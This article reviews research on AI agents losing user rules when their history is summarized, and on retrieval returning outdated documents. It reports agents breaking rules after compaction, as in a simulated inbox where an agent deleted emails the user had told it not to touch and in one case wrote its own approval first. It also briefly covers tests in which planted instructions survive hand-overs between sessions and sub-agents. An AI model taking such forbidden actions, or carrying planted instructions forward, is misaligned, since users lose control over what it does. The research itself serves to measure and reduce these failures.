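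Even a very effective reminder leaves some risk. Suppose repetition raises compliance with the refund limit to 99 per cent for each large request. Over 100 independent requests, the chance of at least one unauthorized payment is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A shop should therefore still use an action check to enforce the refund limit. Repeating a rule makes more sense when code can't easily check it and one lapse in a hundred does little damage, as with a rule about how to speak to an angry customer.

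### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would use current models, put the rule in the system prompt and give the agent a chance to break it, such as by issuing a large refund in a simulated shop. It would need to independently vary the amount of later text, how relevant that text is to the task, whether the agent's earlier actions obeyed the rule, and how often the harness repeats the rule. If dilution causes violations, they should rise with added text even when the agent has obeyed the rule so far. If imitation causes them, they should be rare in that case and common after a history of unauthorized refunds.

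The test should also state the same limit in two ways, as a prohibition ("never refund more than 500 dollars without approval") and as a requirement ("get approval before every refund above 500 dollars"). If agents broke the prohibition more often than the requirement as the session got longer, shops could improve compliance by rewording their rules. Experimenters would have to count refunds in the tool log, because an agent's reply to a customer doesn't reliably show whether it asked for approval first.

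## Do rules survive when the history is summarized?

A harness can repeat a rule only while it still has the wording, which compaction may remove. The model writes the summary to let the agent continue its task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's default prompt for these summaries, which calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention the user's rules. A summary for the refund agent might list the open cases, the orders already checked and the next customer to answer, but omit the 500-dollar limit.

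Summaries also barely grow as the history gets longer, which leaves less room for each detail. With Anthropic's prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reduced 10,000 tokens of tool-use history to 672 tokens on average, and 100,000 tokens to 857, so a history ten times as long produced a summary only about 28 per cent longer.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three ways in which a harness can lose a rule while it assembles the context:

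- Eviction: the rule doesn't reach the decision state at all.
- Semantic weakening: a version of the rule remains, but it permits something the original forbade. "Delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" might become "cleanup artifacts when appropriate".
- Misbinding: the wording survives, but it now governs a different person, object or condition.

A summary can also make a rule stricter. Santos-Grueiro counts this as a reduction in useful work, since an agent that asks for approval too often is annoying but hasn't broken the rule.

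### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a simulated version of Summer Yue's inbox incident. The mailbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A user asked the agent, which ran on gpt-oss-120b, to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool, and no code prevented it from deleting emails without the user's approval.

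The experimenters ran the agent up to compaction 20 times. They then continued from each summary five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going" or "Continue". None of the phrases authorized a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continued sessions.

The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions, which means in five of the 20 summaries. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 followed a summary that had dropped it. If $L$ means that the summary lost the rule, $K$ that it kept the rule and $V$ that the agent violated it, then

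$$P(V) = P(L)\,P(V \mid L) + P(K)\,P(V \mid K)$$

$$0.30 = 0.75 \times \frac{28}{75} + 0.25 \times \frac{2}{25}$$

Losing the rule made the agent much more likely to delete emails. It did so in 37 per cent of the sessions without the rule and in 8 per cent of those with it.

The "0 of 100" result before compaction is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only 20 separate histories. The experiment also had no group that continued past 100,000 tokens with the full history, so some of the rise may be due to the agent reaching a later stage of the job. But that can't explain the difference between 37 and 8 per cent, since both groups had reached the same stage.

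This experiment used OpenClaw's compaction prompt, which has a "Constraints & Preferences" heading for listing any that the user mentioned. Fifteen of the 20 summaries still lost the rule. One of them changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. The restated rule was probably less effective because the summary still described deletion as the task.

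### How often a summary keeps a rule

Wang and colleagues measured retention more broadly by writing 15 rules and putting each into the first user message of 150 long histories. Fifty of the histories came from tool use, 50 from online research and 50 from ordinary chat. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the rule from the summary. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them.

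| Summarizing model | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure is an average retention of 17 per cent, but this depends heavily on which methods are included. One of them keeps only the last five turns, so it could hardly keep a rule from the first turn. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which was also given longer histories of 220,000 tokens, the average is about 6 per cent. The table is more useful because it shows that the same model with the same prompt can keep 98 per cent of rules in one kind of history and 7 per cent in another.

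The chat histories are an especially hard test because each one joins about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first message had to survive many changes of subject. Every rule began with "For the rest of this session". Without that phrase, a summarizer could reasonably have taken the rule as part of an old, finished conversation.

Several other things affected retention:

- **Length.** Retention in the tool-use histories reached about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew.
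- **Position.** With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, a rule in the first message of a 100,000-token tool-use history survived 36 per cent of the time, one in the middle 57 per cent, and one in the last message 80 per cent.
- **Wording.** With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1 per cent of plainly worded rules in the tool-use histories. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 22.0 per cent, and also saying that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised it to 24.1.
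- **Repetition.** Retention rose quickly as the user repeated a rule up to ten times, then levelled off by about 30.
- **Type.** Preferences, such as using metric units, tended to survive best. Rules about process, such as searching the web before answering, did worst.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of position to the distance between the rule and the instruction to summarize, which comes right after the history. In support of this, halving the history raised retention by 23 points for a rule in the first message, which moved much closer to the instruction, but by only one point for a rule in the last message.

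These results suggest compacting early, while the history is short. But a harness that compacts every 10,000 tokens has to do it about ten times to cover what another harness covers in one go. If each round keeps a rule with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it survives all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

That is about the same as the 36 per cent for a single compaction at 100,000 tokens. The real figure could be higher, because a rule that is already in a short summary may be easier to keep the next time. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't show which schedule is better over a whole session.

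Another test used 126 constraints that people had written into real GitHub issues, where users report bugs or request changes. The histories came from coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5 per cent, far more than in the other tests, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

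### Effective retention

A rule can survive in a summary and still have no influence on the agent. To measure the influence, Wang and colleagues gave a model the compacted context and a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the rule. For example, after a rule against sending messages on the user's behalf, the question asked for an email to Sarah, and the model chose between drafting it and sending it. A model that has never seen the rule will still often pick the right answer, so the researchers corrected for this:

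$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{upper}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

Here $ER$ is effective retention and each $c$ is a compliance rate. The upper bound comes from adding the rule after the summary, just before the question. An $ER$ of 1 means that compaction cost nothing in behavior, and 0 means that the model behaved as if it had never seen the rule. These are the rates for tool-use histories and gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt:

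| Context before the question | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 46.1% |
| Full history, rule in the first message | 65.1% |
| Summary of that history | 58.5% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 98.3% |

$$ER = \frac{58.5 - 46.1}{98.3 - 46.1} = \frac{12.4}{52.2} \approx 0.24$$

It would be easy to conclude that compaction destroyed three quarters of the rule's effect. But putting the full history with the rule through the same formula gives only

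$$\frac{65.1 - 46.1}{98.3 - 46.1} = \frac{19.0}{52.2} \approx 0.36$$

Most of the shortfall therefore existed before any compaction. A rule 100,000 tokens back already had little effect on the model's answers, while the upper bound measures compliance with the rule in the best possible place. Qwen3-30B followed the rules more often when given the summary (59.8 per cent) than when given the full history (45.7 per cent), which supports the case for a smaller context.

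Small values of $ER$ also mean little. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting less important tokens, kept none of the rules in these histories but still had an $ER$ of 0.075, apparently because the shorter context itself changed some answers.

A follow-up test gives stronger evidence against compaction. For six of the rules, the model wrote its own reply or tool call instead of choosing between two answers. It complied 73.4 per cent of the time with the full history, 31.8 per cent with the summary and 27.8 per cent when it had never been given the rule. By the same formula, the full history preserved about 63 per cent of the rule's possible effect and the summary about 6 per cent. Agents in use also have to come up with their own actions, so I expect these figures to be closer to practice than the multiple-choice ones.

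### Extracting rules before compaction

If the compaction prompt includes a sentence asking for every lasting rule, retention improves but remains low. In the chat histories, the added sentence raised it from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by giving the job to a separate model. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, along with the agent's previous reply, which helps it interpret phrases like "do that going forward". It checks whether an instruction would still apply several turns later if the user had moved on to something unrelated. If so, it writes the rule as one sentence and adds it to a list. The harness stores the list separately so the summarizer can't change it, and attaches it after each summary.

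The list contained 93.7 per cent of the rules in the tool-use histories, 95.1 per cent in research and 90.3 per cent in chat. Adding it to the summary raised compliance from about 54 per cent to between 93.4 and 96.3 per cent. Reading the user messages took at most about 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens of history. Some of the gain must come from the list's position at the end of the context, but a harness can put the list there anyway.

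The method would probably have caught Yue's instruction, though it missed about 12 per cent of rules about actions, its worst category. It also reads only what the user types, so it would not list a refund limit from a policy document the agent looked up. The retention score counts rules the extractor missed, but not passing requests it wrongly turned into rules. Recording a supervisor's "send this one without asking me" as a rule could do real damage, because the agent might then send others without asking.

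The procedure adds new rules and skips duplicates, so a changed rule may not replace the old one. If the supervisor raises the limit from 500 to 800 dollars, both limits could end up on the list.

### When the user asks for the forbidden action

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when a user requests something that a lost rule forbids. Each episode began with a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The user then gave the agent a series of harmless tasks, followed by a request that broke the policy, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked whether the agent's tool call did what the policy banned.

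The main experiment had 1,323 episodes with seven models. No model broke a policy that was still in its context. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30 per cent overall, ranging from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Agents broke the policy in 38 per cent of the 315 episodes in which a judging model found that the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 90 in which the judge found it was still there. These counts include some episodes with hostile text, and different judges often disagreed about whether a policy had survived. Chen also ran a test that didn't need a judge. Given a summary without the policy, GLM-5.1 violated the policy 60 per cent of the time. When the policy was restored to the same summary, the model never violated it.

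Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the violation rate for each pair, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend on both the summarizer and the agent, although Chen concludes that only the summarizer matters. The summarizer's effect is well supported, as GLM's summaries kept violations low whichever model acted on them. But when DeepSeek and Claude acted on the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the policy in 93 per cent of episodes and Claude in 33 per cent. A company that wants to reduce violations should look at the summarizer first, and then at the choice of agent.

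GLM's summaries weren't reliable in every setup, either. When Chen used a ready-made summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM violated the policy in 14 of 20 runs. The summarizer's instructions or format must have affected the result, much as OpenClaw's prompt did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so that including the policy left less room for everything else. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. A real harness would rarely compress a session into 15 words, but the histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and Wang and colleagues found that longer histories lose far more rules. The 30 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for any particular product and could be too high or too low. Violations also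 rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 per cent after four rounds.

### Protecting the rule

In a test with three models, the effect of compaction depended on where the policy was stored. Compaction didn't increase violations when the policy was in the system message, which the harness preserves instead of summarizing. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. A shop should therefore put its permanent refund limit in the system message, if its harness preserves that message. A limit that the supervisor types during a session needs other protection.

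In Chen's main experiment, pinning the policy reduced violations to zero for all seven models and used about 47 tokens. It didn't make agents too cautious. They completed 99 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 90 per cent when the policy was only in the history. Chen also found that hostile text in an agent's context can make a summary more likely to omit a policy.

Chen's figure of zero is hard to reconcile with the 13 per cent of sessions in which Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails after the user had restated the rule. The difference is probably due to how long the agents had to follow the rule. Chen's agents made one decision soon after the pinned text, while the inbox agent was reminded once and then kept working, possibly through tens of thousands of tokens of email. The inbox agent also used a different model, and its summary may have presented deletion as the goal.

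Santos-Grueiro took histories from real agent runs and placed a rule either in the protected system text or in an early, unprotected message. The study then worked out whether each context manager, the part of the harness that trims the history, would preserve the rule. The original runs had come nowhere near filling their context windows, so the study simulated fuller windows by shrinking the context budget. The table shows how often a rule in an early message survived in AutoGen and OpenHands, two open agent frameworks.

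| Context manager | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, recent messages only | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, first and last messages | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| AutoGen, token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling window | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summary | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Santos-Grueiro tested rules in the protected text under two managers, and the rules survived at every pressure. AutoGen's low figures at a pressure of 0.5 are more surprising, because all the data would have fitted in the window at that level. A manager that keeps only recent messages can discard an early rule while there is still plenty of room, so a larger window won't help unless someone also sets the manager to keep more messages.

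The replay used the recorded lengths of messages, not their text, so it shows when a manager would discard or rewrite an early message but not how well a particular model would summarize it.

### Ninety runs without an unsafe action

In a separate experiment, Santos-Grueiro checked whether losing the rule changed what models did and found no unsafe proposals in 90 runs with five models. This appears to contradict both other studies.

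Part of the explanation is that the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs. In an earlier comparison, models without the policy took a forbidden action in 5 of 48 runs with neutral requests. If that is the true rate, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs is

$$\left(1 - \frac{5}{48}\right)^{20} \approx 0.11$$

So the zero is compatible with a modest risk. It is not compatible with Chen's 38 per cent, which would produce no violations in 20 runs less than once in 10,000 tries:

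$$(1 - 0.38)^{20} \approx 0.00007$$

The tasks must have differed, most likely in whether the model would naturally take the forbidden action. Chen requested that action outright, and when Chen left out the policy altogether, models took it in 47 per cent of episodes. The inbox agent had spent the whole session picking out emails to delete, so deleting them was an obvious next step. Santos-Grueiro's requests were neutral, such as "resolve the ticket", and the agent could complete them safely, so it had no particular reason to disclose a secret or switch off access controls.

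Each study also contains some evidence for this explanation. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific policies, such as writing emails only in English, but by only 6 points for policies against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. When Santos-Grueiro changed the final request so that it conflicted with the missing policy, unsafe actions rose from 5 of 48 runs to 11. With Wang and colleagues' GitHub constraints, models chose the compliant answer at least 80 per cent of the time after compaction, even though most of the constraints had disappeared from the summaries, but the agents' earlier work may also have contained traces of the constraint.

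The studies also used different models, and the tool descriptions in all 90 of Santos-Grueiro's runs contained hints about the policy. Those hints could have kept models from unsafe actions after the policy itself was gone. An experiment that removed the hints and varied only the request would show how much each factor contributes.

By this reasoning, the refund agent is in the dangerous group. A customer asks directly for 800 dollars, paying is the helpful thing to do, and without the limit nothing about the request looks wrong. In Chen's closest equivalent, a 100-dollar limit on purchases, compaction raised violations by 43 points. A shop can test this by removing the limit from a trial agent's instructions and sending it large refund requests. If the agent usually pays, the shop shouldn't rely on a summary to preserve the limit.

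### Memory, sessions and sub-agents

Agents also pass on information through memory files, summaries of earlier sessions and instructions to sub-agents. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem on these routes. They planted unwanted instructions and checked whether these survived the hand-over and affected a later, harmless task. A score of 100 means the agent never encountered the planted text, and 0 means the text survived and affected the later task.

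GPT-5.6 Sol got very different results in different harnesses. Its score for session summaries was 84.3 in Codex, 62.0 in OpenClaw and 40.0 in Claude Code. Its memory scores, in the same order, were 60.0, 38.3 and 39.3. Codex did well on both routes, but its 46.7 for sub-agents was the lowest of the six harnesses that could run that test. A harness that handles one route safely may still be weak on another. Each case ran only once, and the session and sub-agent tests had 30 cases each, so small differences between harnesses don't mean much.

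HarnessSafe complicates the remedy, although it doesn't measure whether legitimate rules get lost. A summarizer that kept every instruction would preserve the supervisor's limit, but also text that should never have had any authority. This is a good reason to record where each rule came from, as ControlCapsule does, and to give sub-agents their rules from that record instead of from what the main agent writes.

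### What field data would settle

None of these experiments shows how often agents lose rules in everyday use. The rate of harm depends on a chain of conditions:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(C)\,P(R \mid C)\,P(L \mid C, R)\,P(V \mid C, R, L)$$

Here $C$ means that the harness compacts the session, $R$ that the session has a rule stored only in the ordinary history, $L$ that the summary loses the rule and $V$ that the agent then breaks it. The inbox experiment gives 0.75 and 0.37 for the last two factors, but its designers made sure of the first two. Suppose that 5 per cent of real sessions reach compaction and 10 per cent of those have such a rule. The result would be

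$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.75 \times 0.37 \approx 0.0014$$

or about 14 sessions in 10,000. With 50 per cent for each of the first two factors, it would be about 690. Both pairs of inputs are guesses, and the answers differ by a factor of 50.

Operators could replace the guesses with measurements from their own logs. According to Santos-Grueiro, public collections of agent runs lack real traffic in which each trusted rule has a known source, a full record of how the harness assembled each context, and a list of the rules present when the agent acted. An operator would also need the resulting tool calls and a record of when users changed or withdrew a rule, so that an authorized refund doesn't count as a violation. The sample should include sessions with no reported incident, because incident reports cover only the cases somebody noticed, and some violations, such as an unapproved 800-dollar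 refund, are unlikely to draw a customer complaint.

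## Can models tell a current document from an outdated one?

A rule can reach an agent intact and still be wrong because it comes from a document that has since been replaced. In March 2026, Amazon confirmed such a case in its online store, where an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company counts the incident among several recent outages. It says the underlying cause was "unrelated to AI", since its systems let one engineer's mistake spread too far, and that AI-written code caused none of the outages.

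Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that Amazon's store had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. In its statement, Amazon didn't identify which outage involved the wiki, so outsiders can't attribute the six-hour failure to the old page. An engineer could also have misread that page without any AI. But if an agent had been allowed to make the change itself, there would have been no engineer who might have questioned the advice.

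### Why search can return the wrong version

Suppose the coffee machine shop has two versions of its refund terms in the same store of documents:

- 2025: "Damaged goods: full refund within 60 days of delivery."
- 2026: "Damaged goods: full refund within 30 days of delivery."

Eight of the nine words are the same. A simple search engine might score a passage by the words it shares with the question. If no word repeats, the cosine similarity is

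$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\sqrt{\text{words in } q \times \text{words in } d}}$$

A customer asks, "Can I get a refund on damaged goods after 45 days?" Each version shares four words with this question, so both score $4/\sqrt{11 \times 9} \approx 0.40$, although only one allows the refund. If the customer remembers the old terms and asks, "Is the refund for damaged goods still 60 days?", the withdrawn version scores higher, at 0.56 versus 0.44.

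Most retrieval systems now compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This hardly helps to tell the two versions apart, because they mean nearly the same thing. Neither sentence contains the key fact that the shop withdrew the first one. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Chinese government notices, which often differ only in their date or issuing office.

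In other cases the new document hardly resembles the old one. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security hole in lodash, a JavaScript library, is "still unpatched". The original warning matches the question almost perfectly. The note announcing the fix mentions a release and a version number, and it ranks 420th among 2,300 documents. If the search returns only the top five passages, the model does not receive the note.

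Bacellar's remedy is to search in two stages. The software first finds a set $A$ of similar documents, then looks for anything that replaces them:

$$\text{cl}(A) = A \cup \{d' : d' \text{ supersedes some } d \in A\}$$

Finally, it drops every document that another document in the enlarged set supersedes. In the lodash example, the first stage finds the warning, and the second finds the release note because both documents concern the same library and the same numbered flaw. The table shows the share of questions for which the search results supported the right answer and included the replacement for every superseded document they contained.

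| Collection | Similarity alone | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Security advisories | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| Overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| US drug records | 6.4% | 77.4% |

The second stage uses rules that a person supplied, such as "a patch release supersedes a warning about the same flaw". The gains therefore show how valuable supersession links are, but not that software can find them on its own.

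### What an outdated document does to a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how models respond to an outdated document in their context. They collected 317 reversals, or questions whose official answer has changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a four-decade doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. For each question, they prepared two documents in the same format, one supporting the old answer and one supporting the new.

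An answer counts as poisoned only if the model was right without any document and wrong after it received the outdated one:

$$P = \frac{\text{answers the old document made wrong}}{\text{answers that were right without it}}$$

This leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The table gives the poisoning rates for the medical questions.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
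| Document with its year | 30% | 37% |
| Document labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Document with its year, plus an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| Document labelled "most current", plus the instruction | 66% | 76% |

The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model already knew. The higher rates therefore partly reflect the model's obedience to the instruction, and the 30 and 37 per cent rates better indicate the effect of an outdated document alone. But the instruction is realistic, because developers often tell models to answer from the supplied documents.

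The same tendency to follow the supplied document also makes retrieval useful. When six open models received the current medical document instead, each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. A model that disregarded every document would avoid errors from outdated ones, but it would also lose these corrections.

Among the other fields, software had the lowest poisoning rates with the instruction, at 17 to 35 per cent. Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest rate in the whole comparison (17 per cent, in software) and the highest (91 per cent, in medicine).

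These figures come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. The main evidence about a newer model is a smaller test of GPT-5.5, in which one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The researchers probably gave GPT-5.5 the same instruction, since they used it in their main comparisons. So the effect hasn't disappeared with better models, but the medical figure is a poor estimate for other fields.

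The refund agent is in a weaker position than any of these models, which had learned the right answer in training. The agent can get the shop's terms only from the shop's documents. If the search returns just the 2025 terms, the model has no information that contradicts them.

### Changing only the date

A model might give a poisoned answer because it ignores dates, or because it detects them but can't determine whether the document has expired. To separate these explanations, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the old document and the same question twice, changing only the question's stated date. The document was still valid on the first date and had expired by the second.

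The researchers then subtracted the rate of old answers after expiry from the rate before it. A gap of 0 means the date made no difference, and a gap of 1 means the model switched to the new answer every time. Two further versions of the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
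|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models almost always switched when the prompt stated when the advice expired, and rarely did otherwise. Their failures are partly understandable, because a document from 2019 may still be valid in 2026, and the two dates alone don't show whether it has been replaced. A model can only know that from its training or from another document. For the refund agent, this means storing "valid from 1 January to 31 December 2025" with the terms, and not just "issued December 2024".

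The smaller models often failed even when given the end date. They also did badly when asked directly whether a medical document was current. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B was uncertain about 76 of the outdated documents. When a separate prompt told them to follow the document, both models still gave wrong or unclear answers to most of the questions they had previously got right, so a model's ability to flag an outdated document when asked may not change how it answers.

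### When both versions are in the context

The poisoning test gives the model only the old document, so it can't show how well a model chooses between two versions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with 144 questions about facts that change. They always included the pages that support the right answer and varied the rest of the context.

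| Other pages in the context | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus republished and invented pages | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Pages that were merely outdated lowered these models' scores by about six points, a much more encouraging result than the poisoning rates. This is probably because the models also had the current page, which contradicted the old one and carried a later date. Hu and colleagues point out that in earlier tests of this kind the newest document was nearly always the right one, so a model could score well just by picking it.

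That shortcut fails when a newer page answers a different question. If someone asks who has won Album of the Year most often, a recent page might name the singer with the most wins, but the right answer could be a sound engineer. It also fails when a website republishes an old story under a new date. When Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of outdated and correct pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

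Asking a model to judge each document before answering helped in the harder cases, though not for every model. When the context included republished and invented pages with their addresses visible, this step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 per cent, while ranking the pages by similarity and date lowered it to 40.3. The score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a weaker model, fell from 34.8 to 19.8 per cent when it judged the documents first. Some models can evidently assess sources better than they normally do, but an operator would have to test its own model before relying on this step.

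### Removing old versions from the index

A shop could instead keep outdated documents out of the search index. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) compared an index that included old versions with one that held only published documents. They wrote outdated versions of six documents from a small invented company, each contradicting the current text on five facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the retrieved documents to answer 30 questions about those facts.

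| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Documents selected by tags and published status | 97% | 215 |
| Keyword search, old versions included | 93% | 655 |
| Keyword search, published versions only | 90% | 725 |

The clean index scored one question out of 30 lower than the index with old versions. That difference is well within chance, so the test gives no evidence that cleaning the index improved the answers. It does include an example of the failure that cleaning should prevent. When asked which error format the company's programming interfaces use, the model received an archived standard and confidently described a format the company had abandoned.

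The tag method led by one or two questions, but in one of those, keyword search missed the right document for reasons unrelated to its age. The researchers also acknowledge that the collection was small and artificial, every question targeted a contradiction, and a single model graded the answers. The lead author's company maintains the software.

Deleting old versions also has a drawback, because some questions are about them. *VersionRAG* (2025) distinguishes questions about what a particular version contained, which versions exist, and what changed between them. A customer disputing a refund the shop refused in 2025 needs the 2025 terms, so the shop is better off keeping them and recording when they applied.

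### Ranking sources

Source ranking uses such records to decide which document governs a case. Suppose a customer of the shop's US store writes on 10 December 2026 that a coffee machine arrived broken 20 days ago. The search finds five documents. The similarity values are invented, and the last column applies a formula that Ahmed and colleagues tested:

$$s = 0.5\cos(d,q) + 0.5\,r + 0.1\,I$$

$r$ is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest to 1 for the newest, and $I$ is 1 if the text explicitly mentions superseding another document. All four sets of terms in the example open with "These terms replace last year's".

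| Document | Similarity | Issued | In force | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terms for 2025: 60 days | 0.84 | Dec 2024 | 2025 | 0.52 |
| US terms for 2026: 30 days | 0.84 | Dec 2025 | 2026 | 0.77 |
| US terms for 2027: 14 days | 0.84 | Dec 2026 | From 1 Jan 2027 | 1.02 |
| Canadian terms for 2026: exchange only | 0.82 | Dec 2025 | 2026 | 0.76 |
| Staff wiki page on refunds | 0.90 | Dec 2026 | No dates | 0.95 |

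The 2027 terms come first because they are the newest, but they don't apply for another three weeks. An agent that followed them would refuse a refund the shop owes. The US terms for 2026, which govern this refund, come third.

A fuller procedure checks each property in turn:

1. **Relevance:** the search collects all five documents.
2. **Jurisdiction:** the customer bought from the US store, so the software removes the Canadian terms.
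3. **Authority:** only the legal department can set refund terms, so the software removes the wiki page.
4. **Effective date:** the software keeps a document only if the date of the case falls within its period of validity. This removes the terms for 2025 and 2027.
5. **Supersession links:** the software checks whether anything replaced or amended the 2026 terms before 10 December. The only link leads to the 2027 terms and takes effect on 1 January.
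6. **Final ranking:** the software orders whatever remains by similarity. If nothing remains, the agent refers the case to a person.

One document is left here. If several current policies remained, the agent would still have to work out which one applies to the customer, which is a separate problem.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) combines similarity, authority, jurisdiction, freshness and provenance in one weighted score, but adds that legal questions may need strict filters first. In a weighted score, the wiki page's strong match and recent edit can make up for its lack of authority, whereas a filter removes the page however well it matches.

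Some systems do weight documents by authority. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) reports that similarity search often ranked commentary above the law itself. In the system it describes, a lower score is better, and the scores of enacted laws are multiplied by 0.6. A law at 0.70 then moves to 0.42 and overtakes a white paper at 0.50, but not one at 0.40.

Strict filters can also fail, because one misread date can remove the right document. DeepKnown, the question-answering service that Wang and colleagues built for government documents, excludes a document only when it has identified the document's attributes with confidence. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time.

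The service scored 97.7 on 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, compared with 88.1 for Google's hosted file search. The developers were testing their own product, and the two systems also differed in their search method and language model, so the 9.6-point gap can't be attributed to the filters alone.

### Links, dates and who supplies them

A supersession link needs to record more than which document is old and which is new. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) lists several relations between legal texts, including partial repeals, corrections, extensions of an expiring rule, and later laws that displace earlier ones without mentioning them. Without a start date on the shop's link to the 2027 terms, the software would have discarded the 2026 terms three weeks early.

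*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that search software should use the validity status the legal system has already established rather than try to infer it. For a company, this means that whoever issues new terms should record which terms they replace and from what date. Older collections often lack such records. The software described in *GVD* (2026) can help by grouping documents into families of versions. It compares their individual rules in both directions, since a revision may reword or drop many of them. But this grouping doesn't establish which version is in force.

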